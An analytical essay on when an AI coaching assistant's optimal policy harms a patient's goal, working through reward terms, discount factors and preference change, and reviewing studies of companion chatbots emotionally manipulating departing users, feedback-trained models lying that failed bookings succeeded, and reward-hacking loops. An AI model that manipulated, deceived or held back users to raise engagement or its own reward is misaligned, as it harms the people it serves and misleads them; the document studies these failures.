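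The patient at s1 works when the discount factor is below about 0.162, abstains between there and about 0.958, and works again above that, because the goal then carries enough weight. Investment projects whose costs and benefits alternate show the same pattern. In *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, Quah and Strulovici (2009) note that a project can have more than one internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which its value is zero. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) credit Amartya Sen with showing in 1975 that greater patience can end a project sooner if ending it has a negative value. An impatient person may keep going just to put off the loss from stopping, and our second patient at s1 does much the same.

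Suppose that this patient's ordinary discount factor is 0.2 and that the AI's only intervention is a message that lowers it to 0.1, making the patient more short-sighted. By the paper's definition, this is a negative effect world. If the AI doesn't send the message at s1, the patient slips back and quits, and the AI gets −4.05. If it sends the message, the patient works and reaches s2, where they continue at their ordinary discount factor, and the AI gets 5.56. The optimal AI therefore sends the message, and the patient recovers because of it.

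The formal theorem still holds in this example because the AI follows a three-window policy, doing nothing at s0, intervening at s1 and doing nothing afterwards. This is the same policy as for our original patient with the encouraging message, so the two patients are AI-equivalent, although one message lowers the discount factor and the other raises it. However, the example shows that it is wrong to describe a negative effect world as one where the intervention has no effect. It doesn't show that harm can be optimal, because the message raises the chance of recovery from 0 to 1 and is therefore helpful under the definition used here. The harmful message for this patient would be one that raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.2, and the AI would never send it.

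The rewards and probabilities in this example are more extreme than any in the paper's simulations, but a milder version of the reversal occurs within the simulated ranges. Suppose the person gets 5 for reaching the goal and 1 for quitting, with penalties of 0.2 for working and 1 for losing progress. When they abstain, they have a 0.5 chance of disengaging and, except at s0, a 0.4 chance of slipping back. With a discount factor of 0.1, working at s1 is worth −0.22 and abstaining −0.35, so they work. With a discount factor of 0.4, working there is worth −0.20 and abstaining −0.17, so they abstain. Nofshin and colleagues gave every simulated person this same increase of 0.3 as the helpful intervention. Such cases may be rare, because this person is at the very edge of the ranges, but they are a reason to check how an intervention changes the threshold before calling it positive or negative.

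### When the direction is safe

Two changes to the model remove the reversal: the person never loses progress, and abstaining leads to disengagement at once. From a state k steps before the goal, with k at least 2, the advantage of working is then a loss at every step before the last, followed by a gain when the person reaches the goal. In symbols, with b for the cost of a step of work, it is

−b − (b + r_d)γ − bγ² − … − bγ^(k−1) + r_g γ^k

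The coefficients change sign only once, from negative to positive, so by Descartes' rule of signs the expression is zero at exactly one positive value of the discount factor γ. The person abstains below that value and works above it. (One step before the goal, the expression is −b + (r_g − r_d)γ, which crosses zero at most once.) Lowering γ can therefore make someone stop working but never make them start, which the proof of Theorem C.2 requires.

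This calculation assumes that work always succeeds. Quah and Strulovici prove more generally that when a person decides when to stop and the payoffs are random, a more patient person never stops earlier, provided that stopping never has a negative value. By the same reasoning, a more patient person in our case still never stops earlier when a day's exercises sometimes bring no progress.

Moore and colleagues analyse an even simpler case, in which the person chooses between a large, distant reward (the goal) and a smaller, nearer one (the distraction), with no burden along the way. If the goal is Δ steps further away than the distraction, its relative value is γ^Δ × r_goal / r_distraction. This ratio always rises with the discount factor γ, so making the person more far-sighted can only make the goal more attractive relative to the distraction. They leave open what happens when intermediate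 rewards are more complicated than a constant burden, such as a penalty for lost progress.

Ruling out lost progress does not prevent harm from being optimal if disengagement is slow. Suppose quitting were worth 9.5 to our original patient instead of 1. At s4, with a discount factor of 0.6, working is worth 5.00 and giving up is worth 1.24. With a discount factor of 0.999, working is worth 8.99 and giving up is worth 9.41, because the patient is then willing to wait the ten or so days that disengaging takes on average. Lowering this patient's discount factor would therefore get them to finish the programme.

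With the original reward of 1 for quitting, even a patient who didn't discount at all would prefer to work from s0, since recovery is worth 10 and the effort subtracts 5. This guarantees a single switching point in every state, so for this patient a message that lowers the discount factor is never helpful.

### What the result needs

The conclusion that harm never pays depends on these assumptions:

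- Recovery is the only source of positive reward for the AI, and disengagement never brings it any. The AI also never prefers a later recovery to an earlier one.
- Every intervention carries a penalty, which rules out ties.
- A person past their threshold keeps working without help until they recover. The chainworld ensures this because the goal gets closer with each step forward while giving up never becomes more attractive, partly because disengagement is at least as likely at s0 as anywhere else.
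- Interventions last a single step, and the person isn't still learning about their own decision problem. Nofshin and colleagues list both as simplifications.
- The person plans optimally and doesn't reason about the AI's intentions.
- The AI knows where the person's thresholds are and how each intervention moves them. The theorem describes the best policy for such an AI, not what an AI does while it is still learning about the person.
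- To judge an intervention by its effect on the discount factor, as Nofshin and colleagues do, we also need to know that a lower discount factor never moves the person's threshold away from the goal. An assessment based on the chance of recovery doesn't need this assumption.

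## Reward terms that make harm pay

The AI in the chainworld gets a positive reward only for recovery, but commercial products often have other objectives. A company may earn money for each day a patient uses its app, spend money for each day the programme runs, or want to reward the AI for small improvements. Adding a term for any of these to the AI's reward can make harm optimal, and each term has a break-even size at which harming and not harming are equally good for the AI.

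All three calculations below keep the patient's rewards and everyday discount factor. They also keep the AI's rewards of 10 for recovery and −5 for quitting, its penalty of 1 per message and its discount factor of 0.9. Running costs and progress bonuses never lead to harm in the original example, so the calculations for them also change what happens when the patient skips a session.

### Pay for continued use

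Suppose the company adds e to the AI's reward for every day the patient spends in the programme, whether or not they exercise. This extra reward stops when the patient recovers or quits. The value of a plan is then e times the discounted number of days in the programme, plus its value without the new term.

A patient who abstains has a 0.9 chance of still being there the next day, and the AI discounts that day by a factor of 0.9, so the expected discounted number of days is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. A patient who works from s2 recovers after three days, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

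| State | The AI's plan | Discounted days of use | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Encourage once, then stay silent | 3.44 | 5.56 |
| s1 | Stay silent until the patient quits | 5.26 | −2.37 |
| s2 | Stay silent while the patient recovers | 2.71 | 7.29 |
| s2 | Discourage every day until the patient quits | 5.26 | −7.63 |

At s1, staying silent reduces the AI's other rewards by 7.93 and adds 1.824 days of use, so the AI stops helping once the reward per day of use, e, exceeds 7.93/1.824 ≈ 4.35. At s2, discouraging the patient every day reduces the other rewards by 14.92 and adds 2.553 days, so it becomes optimal once e exceeds about 5.84. These thresholds are more than two fifths and nearly three fifths of the value of a recovery, respectively. Both thresholds fall as the AI's discount factor rises.

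Neglect comes first because each message carries a penalty of 1. The AI avoids this penalty by staying silent at s1, but incurs it every day if it discourages the person at s2. If the penalty were below about 0.43, discouragement would come first, and with no penalty, it would be optimal from about 3.78.

When e is above about 11.6, the AI again helps the patient move from s1 to s2, but once they are at s2 it discourages them every day. The patient never quits on a day they work, so one encouraging message keeps them for an extra day.

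Neglect doesn't count as a harmful intervention here, because the definition compares an intervention with doing nothing. But the patient at s1 still ends up with no chance of recovery. Anyone who checked this AI only for discouraging messages would find nothing wrong when e is 5, even though the reward for use has already changed its behavior.

### A running cost

A programme can also lose money every day, for example because a clinician supervises it. In the original example, subtracting this daily loss, k, from the AI's reward only strengthens its reasons to help, since patients who abstain stay longer on average than those who recover.

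The effect changes when failure comes sooner than success. Suppose a clinic discharges patients as soon as they skip one session. Quitting then brings the patient a reward of 1 the next day, which is worth 0.6 to them now. At s2 they expect only 0.20 from working, so they quit there and work only from s3. The discouraging message now makes them quit at s3 too, because it lowers their discount factor to 0.4, at which working is worth 0.20 to them and quitting 0.40.

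If the AI stays silent at s3, it incurs the running cost k for two days and then gets the reward for recovery, which gives a value of 8.1 − 1.9k. If it discourages the patient, it incurs the cost of the message and one day of running costs, and the patient quits, which gives −1 − k − 4.5. Discouragement is better when 0.9k > 13.6, or k is above about 15.1. As k rises, the AI again neglects the patient before it discourages them. It stops helping at s1 once k exceeds about 3.76, and at s2 once k exceeds about 6.31.

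A running cost of 15.1 a day is more than the whole reward for recovery, so nobody would run a programme with that cost. The break-even point is much lower in longer programmes. It is about 1.63 a day for a patient who is ten steps from recovery, would work all the way there unaided, and could be stopped by a message.

The simulations by Nofshin and colleagues also include a running penalty, −0.5 for every ordinary step. Over an endless programme, with their discount factor of 0.99, this would add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, exactly the size of their penalty for disengagement. Excluding message penalties, a programme that ends in quitting is therefore worth −50 to the AI whenever the person quits, and even a distant recovery is worth more. Whether or not they chose 50 for this reason, their AI can never gain by getting someone to quit. More generally, an AI never gains from quick failure if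 the penalty for quitting is at least k/(1 − γ), where k is the running penalty per step and γ is the AI's discount factor. With a quitting penalty of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, this holds for running penalties of up to 0.5 a day.

### A bonus for each step forward

Recovery is rare, so an AI rewarded only at the end gets little feedback along the way. A designer might therefore add a bonus b for each step of progress, including the last, given on the day the patient makes it. Suppose also that a patient who skips a session slips back one step instead of risking disengagement, and that the AI loses nothing when this happens.

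The AI can now gain by discouraging a patient at s4, one step from recovery. The patient slips back to s3, the AI collects the bonus when they return to s4 the next day, and then it can discourage them again. This takes a much stronger message than before. If slipping back doesn't bother the patient, the message has to lower their discount factor to about 0.1, where tomorrow's recovery no longer outweighs today's effort.

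Let X be the value of this cycle to the AI, starting from s4. It pays 1 for the message today, receives b tomorrow, and is back where it started the day after:

X = −1 + 0.9b + 0.81X, which gives X = (0.9b − 1)/0.19

Letting the patient finish is worth b + 9, where b is the bonus. The cycle is worth more when 0.71b > 2.71, or when b is above about 3.82. With a bonus of 5, for example, the cycle is worth 18.4 and letting the patient finish is worth 14.

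This patient never quits and never recovers. A single message at s4 would only delay recovery if the AI then left the patient alone. But the AI's optimal plan is to repeat the message every time the patient returns to s4. If the AI skips the message once but otherwise follows that plan, the chance of recovery rises from 0 to 1, so each message is harmful under the definition used here.

Programmers have seen this kind of loop in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. In a boat-racing game, an AI that got points for hitting targets along the course kept circling the same few targets without finishing a lap. A suitable penalty for setbacks removes such loops, and potential-based reward shaping sets that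 penalty so that the best policy stays the same.

### When a means counts as an end

Progress towards recovery is an instrumental goal, something the patient wants because of what it leads to, while recovery is the terminal goal, which they want for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues prove that confusing the two even slightly can produce the worst possible outcome. Their example has three states:

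- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the AI chooses to move, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The AI can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The next step always leads back to the common state.

The AI maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, with no discounting. Under the true reward r, its best policy is to move whenever it can. The designer, however, gives it a proxy, a stand-in reward that mixes r with the value function V*. The instrumental goal has a high value despite its negative reward, because it leads to the terminal goal. Apart from a change of scale or an added constant, which make no difference to the best policy, the proxy is

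(1 − β) × r + β × V*

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Their first theorem says that for any fixed minimum β, however small, there are a large enough M and a small enough ε for which the AI goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest that any policy can get.

In one of their illustrations, where M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the instrumental goal's value is 16.8 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's is 18.9 higher. The two goals are therefore nearly equal in value, although their rewards are −1 and 20. Each trip to the terminal goal takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, so a proxy that assigns a reward above about 1.25 to the instrumental goal makes staying there better than completing the trip. A β of about 0.13 is enough to reach that threshold.

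A designer can make this mistake unintentionally by using reward learning, which infers a reward function from people's choices. Suppose experts compare two moments in a patient's treatment and prefer the one that leaves the patient closer to recovery. They are judging the patient's prospects, but a common method of reward learning attributes their choices to rewards received during those moments. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps in this way, the method, given unlimited data, learns the value function instead of the reward. The AI then stays at the instrumental goal for any M above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 when ε is 1/15. When people compare longer sequences of steps, the method learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

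In 2018, an AI trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* on a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top because reaching the key would have ended the level and, with it, the reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in exposure therapy first resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each success could keep prompting one-minute attempts indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

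According to Marklund and colleagues, a problem is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and it has states with high value but low reward that the AI can visit often. A patient who can slip back fits this description because they can recover only once but can return to s4 many times.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem's result is also severe partly because it uses average reward. A one-off recovery doesn't change an average over infinite time, so an AI that maximised average reward would start the setback cycle as soon as the bonus exceeded 1, the penalty for the message. The AI with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a bonus of 3.82 to start the cycle, because it gives much weight to a recovery that is one day away.

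### When the objective leaves something out

Designers also leave things out of an objective because those things are hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when this must eventually make a person worse off. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, which might represent limited time or money, keeps the attributes from all rising indefinitely. The AI's objective contains fewer than L attributes, and the AI keeps improving those attributes as long as the constraint allows.

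Suppose a patient divides ten free hours a week between the app and the rest of their life, and the AI maximises time on the app. The patient's utility is the square root of the hours on the app plus the square root of the other hours. It is 4.24 when they spend two hours on the app, rises to 4.47 at five hours, and falls to 3.16 when they spend all ten there. If an hour of either were always worth the same to them, the AI's objective would do no damage, because an equally good hour would replace each one lost.

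The main theorem generalises this difference. It applies when, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, provided that an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. The converse is also true. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

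Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by how much of the constraint this uses up. Compactness is guaranteed if three things hold:

- The sensitivity of every attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and shrinks towards zero.
- Utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
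- Raising an attribute always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

The condition on how far an attribute can fall matters as much as compactness. The patient with ten free hours cannot spend fewer than zero hours on the rest of their life, so their utility never falls below 3.16.

In the physiotherapy example, all three new reward terms leave recovery in the AI's objective, so whether harm is optimal depends on their size. If the company instead rewards the AI only for use, leaving out recovery and quitting, the AI withholds help at s1 however small e is, and discourages the patient at s2 once e exceeds about 2.06 instead of 5.84. A patient at s3 still recovers, because no message from the AI can stop them. The damage depends on how much the AI can affect what its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise show that if the AI leaves the omitted attributes unchanged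 and its objective values the others as the person does, every gain for the AI is also a gain for the person.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward the system only for the first two. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It also eventually falls when any other pair of attributes is rewarded. The theorem doesn't establish how long the early gains last, and a company that checked the results during that period would conclude that its objective was working.

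### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, are the closest real products to an AI that is rewarded for continued use. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. A user who says goodbye has a small but clear goal, which is to end the conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do at that moment. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or describing how the chatbot grabbed their arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by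 a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies did so. (The abstract gives the 37% figure for all 1,200 farewells, but it excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.)

The contrast with Flourish suggests that commercial incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app, and it also differs in its purpose. Among the other five, advertising doesn't predict the rate of manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts and had rates of 59%, 57% and 13.5%. Replika and Character.ai, which carried none, were in between at 31% and 26.5%.

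The researchers also tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which the bot gave one of six replies. On average, people who received a neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages and left after 16 seconds, while those told that the bot wanted to say one more thing sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving.

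So these replies do change what people do, as a harmful message must if it is to increase reward. The harm in this experiment was small, since the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. The average was only 43 for the reply that worked by curiosity, which had prolonged conversations the most. This shows how the prospect of losing users later can fail to deter a company from using such replies. However, participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and nobody measured whether users actually left.

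Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewing 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Participants described companions that coaxed them into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited participants on social media, partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can show that such behaviour happens but not how often.

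Neither study shows that a reward for longer use produced the behaviour it found. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or some side effect of training. For example, a chatbot trained on fiction might plead with a departing user because characters in stories do. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines the use of language models for mental health support, treats warmth and human-like cues as deliberate design choices but says that the tendency to agree with users may emerge from training.

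### Models trained on approval

To show that a reward term causes harm, researchers have to train a model on that reward and compare it with the original model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training, on conversations that simulated users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Other language models played the users.

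In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should travel at all. This harms the user's intended goal, because a user who believes they have a ticket has no reason to buy one elsewhere. In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted to hear this. That case is harder to classify by intended goals, because these users had said they strongly wanted to do the harmful thing.

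The starting model behaved well in nearly all the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The comparison between help and harm would predict this, because good advice earned more approval than harmful advice from most users but less from a few. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the trained model from the starting model.

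Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to help, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each training round often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and more often talked users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The experiment is good evidence that approval can reward harm, but it has two limits. First, Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they argue only that some real users would do the same. Second, the conversations lasted one or two turns, so the harmful reply was rewarded almost immediately, whereas an AI that holds a patient back for future payments must accept a loss now for a gain spread over many days. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and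 the models behaved no worse than with short ones.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reused the therapy setting, with language models as judges and no human participants. It found that safety training can reduce or increase the harmful behaviour that emerges from reinforcement learning, depending on how the environment is designed.

Meta has tested an approval objective on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot. They chose the heart partly because it was associated with users returning. Users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in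 the second week. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%. Both versions scored lower than the original on helpfulness and safety in offline tests, and the version with the larger weight lost more helpfulness.

This experiment shows an incentive changing a chatbot's behavior outside a simulation, but Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users were worse off. The chatbot's replies mostly became more cheerful. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot, unlike the companion apps, began to say goodbye too often, repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It learned this because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

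## Discount factors and effects that last

Pay for use, running costs and progress bonuses all give the AI incentives other than the patient's recovery. But even if the AI shares all of the patient's rewards, harming the patient's goal can be optimal for it if it discounts the future more heavily than the patient does.

### Same rewards, different discount factors

Suppose the AI receives the same rewards as the patient: 10 for recovery, 1 for quitting and −1 for each step of work. This patient's everyday discount factor is 0.8, and the AI's is 0.6. At s1 the patient works if left alone, because working is worth 1.14 to them and giving up only 0.29. Working is worth −0.88 to the AI, and giving up is worth 0.13.

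The AI can stop this patient with a message that lowers their discount factor to 0.6 for a step. If each message costs the AI c and it sends one every day until the patient quits, the value X of this plan to the AI is

X = −c + 0.6 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9X), which gives X = (0.06 − c)/0.46

This is more than −0.88 whenever c is below about 0.46, and the patient's chance of recovery then falls from 1 to 0. Even without the reward for quitting, harm is still the better choice for the AI whenever c is below about 0.40, so that reward isn't the cause. The AI in the chainworld never behaves like this because it doesn't count the patient's effort. An AI that does count it, and cares less about the future than the patient does, will find the exercises not worth doing.

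If the discount factors are swapped, so that the patient has 0.6 and the AI 0.8, the patient abstains at s1, where the AI values working at 1.14 and giving up at 0.29. The AI therefore encourages the patient at any cost below about 0.86, and the patient recovers. But the message is still a loss by the patient's everyday valuation, so the AI is again imposing its own time preference on the patient.

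If the two discount factors are equal, the AI does nothing, because the patient already follows the best plan under their shared objective and any message would only add a penalty. Copying the patient's discount factor therefore rules out both harm and help. A designer who wants the app to be useful has to choose a different discount factor, and the patient's stated goal is a reason to choose a higher one.

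An AI with a higher discount factor than the person's isn't always safe. The patient described earlier, who would be very relieved to quit, works at s1 when their discount factor is 0.1. An AI with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.2 values that work at −0.61 and quitting at −0.48. If the message cost is below about 0.13, the AI would make the patient more far-sighted for one step, which would get them to quit.

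### Splitting the difference

A designer who can't decide between discount factors of 0.6 and 0.8 might have the AI maximise the sum of the patient's values at both. For the original patient at s1, with free messages, that sum is 0.26 if the AI encourages them today and 0.42 if it never does. The best plan is to wait three days and then encourage them, which is worth 0.58. Waiting puts off the effort, which raises the value at 0.6, and still allows the recovery that raises the value at 0.8, unless the patient quits in the meantime. The chance of that is 27%.

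But if the patient is still at s1 after three days and the AI recalculates, it gets the same answer and waits another three. It never sends the message, and the patient eventually quits.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes the same trap in someone who discounts play by a factor of 0.5 and work by 0.9. Playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20 to them, and starting work now is worth 3.00, so they play today and, for the same reason, again tomorrow. Playing forever is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that no reward that depends only on the present state and action can combine objectives with different discount factors and still meet some mild conditions. One of these conditions is that what someone prefers today for tomorrow is what they will still prefer when tomorrow comes.

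The AI can escape the trap if it remembers how long it has waited. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners who earn the same amounts but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The first wants to pay for an expansion now, and the second never wants to. Their combined value is highest if they wait exactly two years. The paper proves that a plan that counts steps can always achieve the highest combined value, and that a computer can find such a plan efficiently unless the discount factors are extremely close together.

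Memory makes the compromise workable but doesn't justify it. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" time preference that everyone's rewards should use, which would remove the problem.

### Patience can help or harm

In the first example above, raising the AI's discount factor from 0.6 to 0.75 makes the AI leave the patient alone. When the AI gets a reward for each day of use, a higher discount factor has the opposite effect. The table again uses the original patient at s2 and an AI that gets 10 for recovery, −5 for quitting and −1 per message. The last column gives the daily reward above which the AI discourages the patient every day.

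| AI's discount factor | Discounted days if the patient recovers | Discounted days if the AI discourages them | Break-even pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.37 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.82 | 51.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 5.84 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 9.17 | 3.77 |

A patient who works is certain to use the app for three days and then leaves. A discouraged patient might quit after the first day, so discouragement only adds use from the fourth day onward. Below a discount factor of about 0.39, those later days count for so little that no reward for app use, however large, makes harm optimal. A far-sighted AI gives them nearly full weight, but even an AI that didn't discount at all would need a reward of about 3.57 a day for harm to be optimal, because it loses the recovery and has to keep sending messages.

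A high discount factor gives more weight to future rewards in the AI's objective. This makes the AI more helpful if those rewards come from the person's recovery, but it makes harm more likely to be optimal if they come from months of fees.

The person's own patience also matters if they can respond to the AI's incentives, which the person in the chainworld can't do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who choose whether to open an item but can't control how long they then spend on it. The algorithm maximises time spent. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for 30 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10. Recommending the tempting item yields less time only if the user opens it less than a third of the time, and each time they refuse it, they give up any enjoyment it would have brought.

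Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Adding a button that does nothing except require an extra click considerably shortens the horizon users need, because they can then signal that they dislike an item without giving it up. People whose difficulty is short-sightedness, like the patient, are the least able to defend themselves this way.

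### When an intervention doesn't wear off

So far, every message has lost its effect after one step, as Nofshin and colleagues assume. If effects last, a message costing c pays when

**γ × (V_sent − V_silent) > c**

where γ is the AI's discount factor and the two values are what it expects from the next step onward with and without the message. Previously, these could differ only through what the person did today. Now they can also differ because the message has changed the person. A message that the patient ignores today can therefore still pay, and it is no longer true that help and harm can't both be better than silence in the same state.

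Suppose a patient feels well and doubts that the exercises do anything. The AI could talk them into taking a few days off, so that the stiffness returns and they learn that the exercises help. The setback lowers the AI's reward by 3 and the message lowers it by 1, both now, while the lesson adds 10 five steps later. The intervention increases the AI's total discounted reward when 10γ⁵ > 4, which means the discount factor γ must be above about 0.83. If the patient also has a 0.1 chance of quitting the next day, which gives a reward of −5 and forfeits the 10, the threshold rises to about 0.87.

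Whether the message is harmful depends on what the 10 represents. If it represents a better chance of recovery, the message is helpful under the definition used here, even though it made the patient skip sessions. If it represents a subscription renewed by someone who has lost confidence in managing alone, the message may well be harmful. The AI's calculation is the same in both cases, so knowing its discount factor and the patient's next action isn't enough to tell which case applies.

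An assistant can also let someone fail by staying silent. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulate a person who makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The assistant's advice is always right, but the person follows it only if they are paying attention. Each piece of redundant advice cuts their attention by 30%. Useful advice restores it, and so does a mistake, including one the person made because the assistant said nothing.

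In one run of 100 decisions, the person was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The person made 91% of decisions correctly when the assistant planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. The planning assistant stayed silent in familiar situations, where its advice could only have annoyed the person. When Steyvers and Mayer made the person wrong one time in ten in familiar situations, the best assistant advised only half the time, letting some preventable mistakes happen so that the person would listen later. When they raised the error rate to two in ten, the best assistant always advised.

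These results depend on assumed rules about attention that the researchers have not tested on people. If the rules are roughly right, an AI that intervenes whenever it can is not the most helpful one. The same reasoning would favour prompting the patient only on days when they would otherwise skip.

Dependence works the opposite way, because each message makes the next one more necessary. Suppose that once the AI has encouraged the original patient at s1, they won't work on any later day without another message. With its usual rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the AI then has to send four messages, and helping is worth 3.12 to it instead of 5.56. It would accept a penalty of up to 3.44 for a single message that got the patient started without making them dependent. If the company instead earned 1 for every message, making the patient dependent would be worth 10.00, compared with 7.56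 for avoiding dependence.

The patient recovers in both cases, so the definition of harm used here doesn't distinguish between them. But if the app went offline while the patient was at s2, the patient who could manage alone would continue and the dependent one would stop.

### When the AI changes what the person wants

A patient who becomes dependent on prompts still wants to recover. Other interventions can change what a person wants, and then it is unclear which wants the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds a set of cognitive states for the person to the MDP. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

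In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates the next one at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans for three or more steps. If the interaction is endless and the AI discounts later ratings, it converts him whenever its discount factor is above 0.55.

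Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Keeping the discount factor below 0.55 protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from helping Diana.

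Changing the objective doesn't help either. The table gives the best policy under each of the eight objectives the paper compares, for an AI that meets Bob before he has seen any conspiracy theories, or Diana while she is tired.

| How the AI scores what happens | Does it influence Bob and Diana? |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment, over three or more steps | Yes |
| By their final preferences | Yes |
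| By their initial preferences | No |
| By the preferences they would have had without the AI | No |
| By their preferences at each moment, but without altering how those develop | No |
| By their present preferences, looking only one step ahead | No |
| By one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the choice |
| By requiring an outcome at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences | No |

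Since the two stories are mathematically identical, each objective gives the same result for both. Distinguishing them requires a judgement about Bob and Diana that the model doesn't contain.

Serving the person's initial preferences is the approach closest to the definition of harm used here, but it can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he lives as one. An AI that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him to be a poet anyway.

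The DR-MDP also helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether far-sighted AI is more manipulative. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of cases where the change in preferences is permanent. They prove that an AI maximizing the sum of momentary ratings will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the person can be more satisfied after the change than they ever could have been before it. A longer horizon also makes possible some kinds of influence that take many steps. However, clickbait is optimal for a recommender that looks one step ahead, and stops being optimal once the recommender accounts for the later loss of trust.

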